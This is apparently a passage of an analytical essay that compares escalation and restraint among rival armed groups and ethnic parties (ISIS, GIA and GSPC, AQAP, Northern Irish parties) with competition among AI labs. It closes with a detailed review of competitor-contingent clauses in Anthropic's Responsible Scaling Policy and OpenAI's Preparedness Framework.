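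Polo and Welsh assembled data on 290 organizations that used terrorism in civil wars between 1970 and 2018. Of these, 36% attacked another armed group at least once. Polo and Welsh measured the share of each group's attacks that hit civilian targets, such as private citizens, businesses, journalists and schools, rather than the government, police or military. They adjusted for each group's ideology, foreign sponsorship and control of territory, and for the number of groups in the country. The expected share of attacks on civilians was about 63% for a group that was not fighting rivals and about 48% for one that was. The share also fell as a group attacked its rivals more often.

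Polo and Welsh then studied the Islamic State (ISIS) in Syria from 2013 to 2018. ISIS was a hard case for their argument because about 70% of its attacks there were on civilians. They compared months in which ISIS fought other militants in a district with months in which it did not, allowing for lasting differences between districts and for changes from year to year. The expected share of its attacks that targeted civilians was about 60% without such fighting and about 15% with it. The number of attacks on civilians was also lower with it, so ISIS was not just adding attacks on soldiers. This estimate rests on only 129 district-months, and ISIS fought rivals in 17 of the 65 districts.

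Polo and Welsh give two reasons for the shift. First, brutality erodes a group's legitimacy, which hurts the group more when it is fighting both the government and a rival, because it needs recruits, supplies and information from civilians on two fronts. Second, civilians caught in the crossfire are less willing to tolerate being attacked, and they can turn to the government or the rival for protection. In 2013, ISIS's public executions and strict rule helped provoke large demonstrations in Raqqa and Aleppo. When ISIS fought several rebel groups in 2014, it opened complaint offices and set up committees to manage electricity, health care and street cleaning. It provided services in 11 of the 17 districts where it fought rivals, but in only 7 of the other 48.

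Evidence from Colombia supports the assumption that civilians notice restraint. *Out-Competing Rivals* reports a survey experiment with nearly 2,400 people in 54 municipalities where several armed groups competed. Respondents compared hypothetical groups and judged a group less negatively if it limited its violence or provided services.

If legitimacy is the reason, restraint should be strongest where a group shares an audience with the rival it is fighting. Polo and Welsh found that ISIS killed fewer civilians where it shared an audience with its rivals, and more where the audiences differed. Another test is less convincing. They expected more restraint in Sunni Arab areas, where ISIS drew its support, but the share of attacks on civilians fell by about 70% both there and elsewhere. Foreign backing also made no difference to restraint, although a group with outside money should depend less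 on local people. Polo and Welsh argue that opening a second front strains every group in the short term.

Their other reason is that brutality has diminishing returns. A group can't keep making its attacks deadlier, and a shocking tactic becomes routine once rivals copy it. When groups fight each other, the fighting also shows which is stronger, so a group has less need to prove itself by attacking civilians. Attacking civilians while losing to a rival could even make it look weak. In this account, attacking a rival directly is a substitute for outbidding, because both are ways to take the rival's place.

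Polo and Welsh therefore warn against taking the common comparison between militants and firms too far. They accept it when groups compete nonviolently for the same supporters, but firms don't usually try to destroy each other by force. AI labs don't either, so the ISIS result gives little reason to expect that fiercer competition alone will make labs more careful. Diminishing returns apply to labs more easily. A lab that announces a breakthrough soon after two rivals have done the same will probably get less attention, and may then look for a different kind of claim.

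The study measures a form of competition in which groups have partly replaced outbidding with fighting, so it is also not a direct test of outbidding for support, though it may help show where outbidding stops.

### Why the tests disagree

The studies differ in how they measure competition and in what they count as escalation.

| Study | Measure of competition | Outcome | Result of more competition |
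|---|---|---|---|
| Findley and Young | Number of groups in a country | Number of attacks | Little support for an increase |
| Nemeth | How evenly groups of one ideology share attacks | Attacks per group | Fewer |
| Conrad and Greene | Number of groups in a country | Worst attack of the year | More severe |
| Conrad and Spaniel | Number of groups in a country | Total violence and violence per group | More in total, less per group |
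| Polo and Welsh | Attacks on other groups | Share of attacks on civilians | Lower |

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different outcomes. Nemeth, like Conrad and Spaniel, found fewer attacks per group, which is compatible with a rise in the total. The size of the drop is harder to reconcile, because a third equal rival lowers each group's effort by about 11% in the simple contest model, whereas Nemeth's estimates imply that attacks per group fall by roughly half. Findley and Young's results still conflict with Conrad and Spaniel's, because both pairs related the number of groups to total violence over largely the same years.

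One likely reason is that the number of groups is a poor measure of rivalry. In *Introducing ViNSAR*, Conrad, Greene and Phillips (2023) collected direct evidence of rivalry among nearly 500 rebel groups, terrorist organizations and pro-government militias in Africa and Asia between 1990 and 2015. Their research assistants searched news archives and other sources for signs that one group had denounced, threatened or attacked another. They found a rivalry in only 562 of 17,797 cases, each a pair of groups in one year. India had the most rivalries, 111, but out of more than 7,500 cases. South Africa had relatively few groups but the highest proportion of rivalries, because of the conflict between the African National Congress and pro-government militias in the early 1990s. The correlation between rivalry and the number of groups in a country was slightly negative, about −0.15.

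Conrad and colleagues found that observed rivalry was more clearly linked to violence than the number of groups was. They estimated that a pair of groups with no rivalry killed about 12 civilians in a year and a pair of rivals about 26. The number of groups predicted civilian deaths in only some parts of the same data. Rivalries that stayed verbal were also associated with more civilian deaths, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The verbal result matters for labs because their rivalries are almost entirely verbal and commercial.

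The result does not establish that rivals were competing for supporters. Such competition should make the link stronger between groups that fight for the same cause, but deaths were about 1.9 times as high for rivals with the same kind of cause and 2.3 times as high for rivals with different ones. A brutal war could also produce both rivalries and civilian deaths without either causing the other.

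The finding also seems to contradict Polo and Welsh. The difference in measures can explain only part of this at most. A group can kill more civilians while directing a smaller share of its attacks at them. If it goes from 10 attacks a year, 6 of them on civilians, to 20 attacks, 9 of them on civilians, the share falls from 60% to 45%. But Polo and Welsh's results also held when they used the number of attacks on civilians. The two studies also cover different groups and regions, and one counts deaths while the other counts attacks.

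Another weakness of counting groups is that they do not appear at random. A weak government, local sources of money and a sympathetic population can all attract armed groups and make violence easier. Gassebner, Schaudt and Wong (2022), in *Armed Groups*, found a case in which a new group appeared for an unrelated reason. The Baloch Liberation Army, a separatist group in Pakistan, had two factions led by brothers who disagreed about its leadership. Their father, a powerful tribal leader, prevented an open break until he died of a brain hemorrhage in June 2014. The younger brother's faction then became a separate organization, the United Baloch Army.

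Gassebner and colleagues compared districts where the original group had been more active with other districts, before and after the split. They estimate that one additional armed group increased political violence by 50 to 60%. The two groups had similar goals and sought the same recruits and donors, as outbidding requires. Neither infighting nor a government crackdown explained the increase. The original group lost members and resources in the split but made up for this with cheaper kinds of attack. It carried out its additional attacks mainly in districts where other groups were active. This is stronger evidence that competition causes violence than any of the correlations across countries, although it comes from a single split in one conflict.

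### What a study of AI labs should copy

The number of frontier labs measures rivalry no better than the number of armed groups does. A careful study would pick pairs of labs and look for evidence that they compete for the same people: customers who choose between their models, investors who compare them, or researchers with offers from both. It could also record when one lab criticizes another or names it in a safety policy, much as Conrad and colleagues recorded denouncements, but public criticism alone would not show that the labs compete for the same people.

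Researchers should also measure rivalry separately from the escalation it is meant to explain. If they classed two labs as rivals because both had made bold claims, competition would seem to explain those claims even if something else had caused them. Nemeth's measure had a version of this problem.

Labs can escalate by taking more serious steps as well as by making more claims. Abandoning a promise to withhold a dangerous model is much more serious than publishing twice as many benchmark results, but it can take a single edit, so a count of announcements wouldn't capture it. A study could rank such changes, as Conrad and Greene ranked attacks, to separate a delayed safety report from a canceled test or a dropped promise to withhold a model. It should distinguish labs that kept a promise from labs that never made one, because only the first group has shown restraint, even though neither has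 broken a commitment. The study should also track what each lab strengthens, because a lab might weaken one safeguard and add another in response to the same rival.

There are too few frontier labs for the statistical methods used on armed groups, so the evidence has to come from individual cases. The most useful cases would resemble the Baloch split, where competition changed for a reason unrelated to the behavior being studied. If a new lab enters because the market is booming, the boom could also explain why its rivals make bolder claims.

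## Rivals that competed through restraint: Algeria, Yemen and Northern Ireland

An organization can also try to win supporters by escalating less than its rivals. Polo and Welsh linked restraint toward civilians to open fighting between armed groups. In *Restrained Insurgents*, Mark Berlin and Stephen Rangazas argue that a group may hold back simply to look better than a more brutal competitor. They call this strategic restraint and apply the term only to groups that could have killed more people, since a weak group may kill few for lack of means.

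Berlin and Rangazas draw on the economics of product differentiation, which Conrad and Greene had used to explain why groups turn to more shocking attacks. If customers want different things, a firm can serve the ones its competitor neglects. Similarly, supporters of a rebellion may all approve of attacks on soldiers but disagree about killing civilians. If opinions vary widely, a group that spares civilians can attract people who dislike massacres, and they won't switch to a rival just because it attacks more often. But groups can stand out only by attacking more when the whole audience wants much the same level of violence. Berlin and Rangazas think this happened in the Palestinian case, where most groups were competing for the part of the public that favored more violence.

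Support for violence can shift suddenly. Massacres by an established group may turn its supporters against violence and allow a more restrained newcomer to compete. Repression or failed peace talks may instead increase support for violence and bring in a more violent newcomer, and an established group then has to stress its restraint to keep the supporters it has. Established groups struggle to adapt to such shifts because they would have to retrain their fighters and disappoint members who joined for the violence.

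Berlin and Rangazas tested the argument on jihadist groups. Many scholars expect these groups to escalate when they face competition, partly because they assume the groups care more about spiritual reward than about public approval.

### Algeria, 1998–2004

Algeria's civil war began after the army canceled elections in January 1992 and killed an estimated 150,000 people. The Armed Islamic Group (GIA) was among the strongest rebel groups and steadily widened its targets to include foreigners, journalists, teachers and students. Antar Zouabri, its leader from 1996, eventually declared the entire population guilty of apostasy. In 1997 the GIA committed a series of massacres, often with knives and machetes.

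Another Islamist force, the Islamic Salvation Army, had tried to set itself apart by attacking mainly soldiers, police and officials. It gained little, because the massacres turned Algerians against all Islamist rebels and the government portrayed them as one ultra-violent movement. According to Luis Martinez, a scholar of the war whom Berlin and Rangazas quote, the Algerian army even went easy on the GIA, hoping that its violence would drive away the Salvation Army's supporters. The Salvation Army declared a ceasefire in October 1997. Its failure suggests that a restrained group can suffer for a rival's brutality if the audience does not distinguish between them.

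The ceasefire left room for a group that would keep fighting the government but spare civilians. Commanders who had broken away from the GIA filled that role around 1998 by founding the Salafist Group for Preaching and Combat (GSPC). The GSPC shared the GIA's radical goal of an Islamic state and rejected any truce. But it proclaimed that "the end does not justify the means", and in an early statement posted in eastern Algiers it condemned the GIA for massacring innocent people. When a bomb killed someone at a bus station in 2001, the GSPC denied responsibility and repeated its promise not to target the population. It issued a similar denial after a market bombing in 2002. Groups that compete through violence, by contrast, have an incentive to claim even attacks they did not commit.

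### Yemen, 2015–2021

Al-Qaeda's Saudi and Yemeni branches merged in 2009 to form al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP). The group seized territory in southern Yemen in 2011 and alienated residents with amputations and beheadings. Captured al-Qaeda papers include a letter in which AQAP's leader, Nasir al-Wuhayshi, recommended being lenient and introducing religious rules gradually.

In November 2014 the Islamic State announced a Yemeni branch and declared every other jihadist group in the area void. Some AQAP members defected to it. In March 2015 Islamic State suicide bombers attacked mosques in the capital, Sanaa, during Friday prayers, killing and injuring nearly 500 people. AQAP denied involvement and cited al-Qaeda's guidelines against attacking mosques, markets and public spaces. The next year it denied involvement in an attack on a Catholic-run home for the elderly in which four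 nuns died. It also apologized for accidentally killing civilians in attacks on the army, and offered to pay for the damage. In its publications, AQAP accused the Islamic State of extremism that served the enemies of Islam.

### What the attack records show

The table compares the four groups' attacks, in Algeria from January 1997 to December 2004 and in Yemen from January 2015 to March 2021. Berlin and Rangazas took the counts from the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data Project, a database of political violence.

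| | GIA | GSPC | Islamic State in Yemen | AQAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 453 | 235 | 297 | 921 |
| Attacks on civilians | 356 (79%) | 41 (17%) | 40 (13%) | 94 (10%) |
| Civilians killed | 6,142 | 105 | 316 | 136 |
| Deaths per attack on civilians | 17.3 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 1.4 |

The GIA killed far more civilians than the GSPC, but the totals overstate the difference during their rivalry. They start about a year before the GSPC existed and more than two years before its first recorded attack, so they include the massacres of 1997. Berlin and Rangazas add that the GIA kept targeting civilians in its final years, while competing with the GSPC. The GSPC's deadliest recorded attack on civilians killed 16 people, and 109 of the GIA's attacks killed more than that. Inexperience probably does not explain the GSPC's lower toll, because many of its members had fought for the GIA for years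 and the group regularly ambushed soldiers and police.

In Yemen, AQAP attacked civilians more than twice as often as the Islamic State did but killed fewer than half as many. Almost the whole difference comes from eight Islamic State attacks, mostly bombings in Sanaa, which killed 261 of the group's 316 civilian victims. Its other 32 attacks killed an average of 1.7 people. AQAP therefore showed restraint more by avoiding mass killings than by leaving civilians alone.

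The Yemeni counts start after the Islamic State had arrived, so we can't tell from them whether AQAP became more restrained in response. Al-Wuhayshi's letter suggests that AQAP had already learned from its failure to govern, and al-Qaeda had been softening its image for several years. Berlin and Rangazas set out to explain when a restrained group can survive among violent rivals, and they say a group may prefer restraint because of its leaders, ideology or past.

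### Whether support followed

Nobody polled the supporters of these groups, so Berlin and Rangazas infer support from the groups' growth and survival. The GSPC quickly gained several thousand fighters, became strong in a mountainous region where the GIA had controlled the main roads, and outlived the GIA, which was inactive by 2004. Restraint evidently did not prevent the GSPC from growing, though Martinez was unsure how much popular support it had. In the following years, government amnesties, counterterrorism and the departure of fighters for Iraq shrank the group.

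The GSPC's restraint did not last. It joined al-Qaeda in September 2006, and in April 2007 it carried out its first suicide bombings, which killed more than 30 people in Algiers. Other Algerian groups had avoided the tactic even in the worst years of the war. The GIA was gone by then, so the timing fits the idea that the GSPC had held back to distinguish itself from the GIA. But the GSPC also had a new audience in al-Qaeda's international network, which could have encouraged the change even if the GIA had survived.

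Elisabeth Kendall, a researcher whom Berlin and Rangazas cite, concluded that the Islamic State's brutality alienated Yemenis and let AQAP pose as the acceptable face of jihad. That is good evidence that the Islamic State lost support by escalating, but weaker evidence that AQAP gained it, because the people the Islamic State alienated may not have turned to AQAP.

### Ethnic outbidding and the Northern Irish election of 2003

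Political parties can outbid each other without violence. Alvin Rabushka and Kenneth Shepsle set out the theory of ethnic outbidding in 1972, and Donald Horowitz developed it in 1985. *Winning Peace Frames* (Moore, Loizides and colleagues, 2013) describes how it works. Voters from two ethnic groups cluster at opposite ends of a single scale, and hardly anyone votes for the other group's parties, so a party can gain votes only from rivals within its own group. If it compromises with the other side, a rival accuses it of selling out. It can protect itself by taking a harder line, but the rival can then take an even harder one. The theory predicts that politics will move toward the extremes until compromise becomes impossible.

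In Northern Ireland, unionists, who are mostly Protestant, want to remain in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who are mostly Catholic, want a united Ireland. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 set up an elected Assembly and a government in which both communities share power. The moderate Ulster Unionist Party (UUP) then led the unionists, and the moderate Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP) led the nationalists. Harder-line rivals overtook both in the 2003 Assembly election, which seemed to fit the outbidding theory. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), which had opposed the Agreement, won almost 26% of the vote to the UUP's 23%. Sinn Féin, the political wing of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), won 23.5% to the SDLP's 17%.

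Mitchell, Evans and O'Leary (2009), in *Extremist outbidding in ethnic party systems is not inevitable*, accept that moderate voters switched to the harder-line parties but deny that this made politics more polarized. They had published the main survey results earlier, in *Changing Party Fortunes* (2005). Interviewers questioned 1,000 adults at home between November 2003 and February 2004. They found that 24% of those who had voted for the UUP in 1998 said they had moved to the DUP, and 19% of SDLP voters said they had moved to Sinn Féin. The harder-line parties kept more than 90% of their own voters.

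Opinions on several of the main issues moved the other way.

| | 1998 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for compulsory power-sharing, everyone | 72% | 84% |
| Support for compulsory power-sharing, Protestants | 62% | 76% |
| Opposition to joint bodies with the Irish Republic, Protestants | 29% | 22% |
| Support for disarming paramilitary groups, Catholics | 83% | 93% |

The two communities were agreeing more about the Agreement's principles but drifting apart in their view of the deal itself. In the same survey, 65% of Protestants said they had voted for it in 1998, but only 45% said they would do so again, while Catholic support remained overwhelming. The actual fall in Protestant support was probably smaller, because Moore and colleagues put it at 55% in the 1998 referendum. Only about a fifth of DUP supporters said they would vote for the Agreement, compared with two-thirds of UUP supporters.

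### Tribune parties and power-sharing

Mitchell and colleagues explain the result through "ethnic tribune parties", named after the officials who defended the common people of ancient Rome. A tribune party is uncompromising about its community's identity but pragmatic about sharing out money and posts. Many voters wanted peace and a working government, with the toughest available representative inside it. This resembles Kydd and Walter's point that people may choose a hard-line negotiator to get a better deal, except that here voters also wanted the deal to survive.

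ARK's *Northern Ireland Assembly Elections Study* (2003) found that 53% of respondents thought the DUP had been the most effective voice for unionists, while 35% named the UUP. Even among UUP supporters, 39% chose the DUP. On the nationalist side, 51% of SDLP supporters thought Sinn Féin had been more effective than their own party. These answers fit the tribune account, but they don't prove that effectiveness drove the vote, because people may also come to see a party as effective after it starts winning.

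The rules for forming a government gave the harder-line parties a reason to take part. Ministries go out one at a time, each to the party with the highest value of

seats ÷ (ministries already received + 1)

If four parties hold 33, 25, 24 and 18 seats, each receives one of the first four ministries. The largest party then takes the fifth, because half its seats (16.5) is more than half of any other party's. A party that wins more votes therefore gains more power without having to win the other community's acceptance, but only if it joins the government.

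An earlier attempt, the Sunningdale Agreement of 1973, lacked this feature. It set up a government of moderate unionists and nationalists. Unionists who opposed it stayed outside and supported a strike that paralysed Northern Ireland and brought down the government in 1974. After 1998 the DUP took its ministries but rotated its ministers and refused to talk to Sinn Féin, so it could claim to be outside the process without wrecking it. Under a further agreement in 2006, the harder-line parties no longer had to vote for each other's candidates for the two top posts. The next year the DUP's founder, Ian Paisley, and Sinn Féin's Martin McGuinness, previously sworn enemies, were leading the government together.

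### Evidence from Cyprus and from later elections

Moore and colleagues regard the DUP's victory as successful outbidding. The DUP accused UUP leaders of selling their souls for office, and Paisley called a police reform an ethnic cleansing of Protestants. But the DUP moderated after winning and went on to govern with Sinn Féin, so the spiral the theory predicts did not follow. In their account, power-sharing did not prevent outbidding, but it moderated the parties that won by it.

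Their comparison with Cyprus raises doubts about how much depends on power-sharing, because outbidding failed there even though the two communities did not share a government. In 2004 Greek Cypriots voted on the Annan Plan, a United Nations proposal to reunite the island as a federation, and 76% rejected it. The Democratic Rally was the only major Greek Cypriot party to campaign for the plan, against the wishes of 65% of its supporters. Three rival parties had opposed the plan and could expect to take those voters. Yet the Rally's share of the vote fell only from 34% in 2001 to 30% in 2006, and it recovered to 34% in 2011. Its leader won the presidency in 2013.

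Moore and colleagues argue that outbidding succeeds over the long term when a party voices its community's grievances and offers a believable way to address them. The DUP promised to defend unionists more effectively within a system most of them wanted to keep. The Greek Cypriot hard-liners offered no way out of a stalemate that many voters feared would make partition permanent. Their argument is plausible but hard to test, because a party's plan is easier to call believable once the party has won. A simpler explanation is that the Rally never had to put an unpopular settlement into practice, whereas the UUP had to answer for prisoner releases, police reform and Sinn Féin's place in government.

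*The Evolution of Party Policy and Cleavage Voting under Power-Sharing* (Tilley, Garry and Matthews, 2019) coded every manifesto that the four main Northern Irish parties issued for the five Assembly elections from 1998 to 2016. Nearly three-quarters of the codable sentences in the DUP's 1998 manifesto expressed unionism, and by 2016 fewer than 10% did. The gap between the DUP and the UUP had closed by 2011. In 1998 strongly unionist Protestants were twice as likely to vote for the DUP as for the UUP, but by 2016 strength of unionism made almost no difference to the choice between them.

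The measure records how much a party writes about the union, and a party could write less about it without giving up any demand. The nationalist parties also converged less, and strongly nationalist Catholics were still much more likely to vote for Sinn Féin in 2016. Tilley and colleagues suggest that Sinn Féin's links to past IRA violence make voters slower to believe it has become moderate. Moderation within each community also did not settle the disputes between them, and disagreements between the DUP and Sinn Féin destabilized the government after the 2016 election.

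Once the DUP had moderated, a harder-line party could try to outbid it. Traditional Unionist Voice split from the DUP in 2007 to do so, but it won between 2.5% and 3.4% of the vote in the Assembly elections of 2011, 2016 and 2017, which Tilley and colleagues treat as a clear failure. It did much better in the 2009 European election, when its leader won 13.7% and the DUP's share fell from 32% to 18%, according to a table by Moore and colleagues. No ministries in Northern Ireland depended on that election. The difference is what one would expect if shared office restrains outbidding, though voters often use European elections to protest at little risk.

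### Conditions for restraint

The cases suggest three conditions that favor restraint. Only the first was present in all of them.

| Condition | Cases | Shown | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audience bears the cost of escalation | Algeria, Yemen, Northern Ireland | Brutality alienated Algerians and Yemenis; most people in Northern Ireland wanted power-sharing | Restraint won the support that rivals lost |
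| A more extreme rival already exists | Algeria, Yemen | The GSPC and AQAP condemned their rivals and killed fewer civilians per attack | The rivalry caused the restraint |
| Institutions reward cooperation after the contest | Northern Ireland | Harder-line parties shared office, and the unionist parties' manifestos converged | Power-sharing caused the change, more than the end of violence or outside pressure did |

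An audience can also be divided over violence. In Uruguay, the Tupamaros guerrillas gained recruits through more violent attacks but lost much of their wider popularity. Research that Berlin and Rangazas cite found that the Islamic State's most brutal propaganda reduced its general support and appealed only to its most extreme followers. A group that needs fighters more than public approval may therefore escalate even if most people object.

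AI labs meet these conditions unevenly. The people harmed by a weaker safeguard may not be the users or investors who fund the lab. A lab that advertises caution can point to less careful rivals. But if the public and regulators treat all AI companies alike, it may share the blame for a rival's accident, much as the Islamic Salvation Army suffered for the GIA's massacres. And no institution guarantees a lab a share of the market in return for cooperating with its competitors.

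## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Several AI labs have tried to deal with competition by putting competitor-contingent clauses in their safety policies, which make a safeguard depend on what rival labs do. Some let a lab lower its safeguards if a rival is careless, and others oblige it to raise them if its rivals are careful. The policies are public and dated, so anyone can check whether one lab cut its safeguards after another did.

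### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic introduced the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy focused on catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes (Anthropic, 2023). Under its if-then commitments, Anthropic had to have stricter protections against misuse and theft if, for example, a model became able to help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

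Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund trace what became of that commitment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post for the AI governance research organization GovAI that gives their own views. They write that the first version had only a narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it.

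Version 2.0, released in October 2024, had a much broader exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The exception no longer required the rival to be a bad actor or a catastrophe to be near. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to regulate the risk.

Anthropic's main promise hardly changed. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both open with that commitment, with the broader exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle, but that many readers took the promise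 to pause as binding and Anthropic did not correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, similarly wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers did not hold to similar ones, but that it had been easy to get the impression the company was binding itself in advance.

Some cuts did not concern competitors. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, and it activated ASL-3 for its models the same month. It said that few employees could steal a model and that most of the danger came from outside users getting around the safeguards. A critic could say that Anthropic relaxed the standard just as it came due, but that would suggest the standard was expensive to meet, not that rivals prompted the change.

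### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic rewrote the policy completely on February 24, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever other labs do from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry. The company says it cannot commit to the second group on its own.

Its main argument is that AI safety is a collective action problem, because the overall risk depends on every developer and one lab's safeguards cannot make the world safe. If a careful lab paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful lab would also fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore thinks a pause by one lab could make the world less safe. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

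Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Tests of dangerous abilities had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results did not show that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

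This last difficulty would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors. But under the old policy, a lab that could not build a required safeguard would have had to stop. The difficulty is a reason to change the policy only if stopping is unacceptable, and Anthropic thinks it is unacceptable because of its rivals.

The argument also depends on Anthropic's own judgment that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. Any lab could believe the same about itself, and if all of them did, none would pause.

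### What GovAI's researchers concluded

Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had lowered the starting point for future safeguards but had not lowered any already in place. Anthropic previously started from a high level of protection and could reduce it if competitors did not adopt similar protections. It now starts from a lower level and promises stronger protections only if competitors have them or if it has a clear lead. It still promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests.

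The rules for AI systems that can do AI research show the difference. Under the old policy, a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would have required the company to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Even at the higher threshold, the policy only recommends that the industry make a strong argument for safety and have security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a model.

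In return, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more positively. They reason that if Anthropic could not build adequate safeguards in time, it could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. Using the exception would tempt it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They prefer the third choice because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow.

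Williams and Freund still see a loss, because deploying a model in breach of a pause commitment would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and might have brought in regulators. An actual pause would have credibly signaled danger, much as Gorbachev's arms cuts credibly signaled peaceful intent. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while justifying the model's release won't have the same effect. They also argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, and that it could, with little downside, have made more unconditional promises, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

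The lower starting point matters even if labs have good intentions. Suppose two labs each prefer strong safeguards as long as the other has them. If they start with strong safeguards, and each promises to keep them unless the other drops them, the safeguards can last indefinitely. But if they start with weaker ones, and each promises to strengthen them once the other has, both can wait indefinitely.

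### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Appendix A of Anthropic's new policy sets out the commitments that depend on what its competitors do. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines these as models that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research, either because they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or because AI has dramatically accelerated progress.

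| Scenario | What has to be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it can |
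| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment applies only while Anthropic has a large lead, when caution is easiest because it can slow down and still be first. The second protects Anthropic from being the only lab to slow down. The third is the only one that a single careful competitor can trigger, and Williams and Freund welcome it as support for a race to the top. But it exempts Anthropic from copying any safeguard that would be a greater burden for it than for the competitor.

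Neither scenario that can require a delay covers the situation that originally worried Anthropic, in which competitors are close and at least one is careless. One such competitor rules out the second scenario, which requires strong evidence about all competitors. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but it does not promise to.

The policy also treats uncertainty differently now. Version 2 let Anthropic weaken its safeguards only after concluding that a rival lacked equivalent ones, which favored keeping them when the evidence was unclear. Appendix A requires a delay only if there is clear or strong evidence, so uncertainty favors going ahead. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies.

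A separate rule makes it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse in private. If Anthropic judges that the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, its Risk Report must compare its abilities and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what Anthropic did to encourage regulation. If the comparison is a major factor in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, must both approve the report. Anthropic still writes the report and decides what to leave out of the public version.

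### Changes since version 3.0

Anthropic issued four revisions between April and July 2026. In version 3.1, it made explicit that it might pause even when Appendix A did not require it to. In version 3.2, it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, it mainly revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

Version 3.4, effective July 8, tightened the policy in some ways and loosened it in others. Anthropic must now disclose whenever it removes material from a public Risk Report, but it has to show the complete report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic also clarified that its threshold for automated research would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Its policy page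 still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2, 2026.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on November 10 Anthropic told US financial regulators that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had said that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold.

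It is unclear what this means for Appendix A. The determination is based on the pace of progress rather than on one finished model, and the first scenario would apply only if Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor was close. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company paused general releases of new advanced models later that month, though a lab can pause without any clause requiring it to.

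The announcement gives weak support to one argument for version 3.0. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that it had reached a threshold, because a declaration could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Nine months after removing that disincentive, Anthropic declared that it had reached one, but the models had also improved a great deal in the meantime.

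### OpenAI's clause and its conditions

OpenAI added a competitor-contingent clause of its own on April 15, 2025. Its Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model with High capability must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, and a model with Critical capability needs them during development as well. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said that it might adjust these requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions:

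1. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

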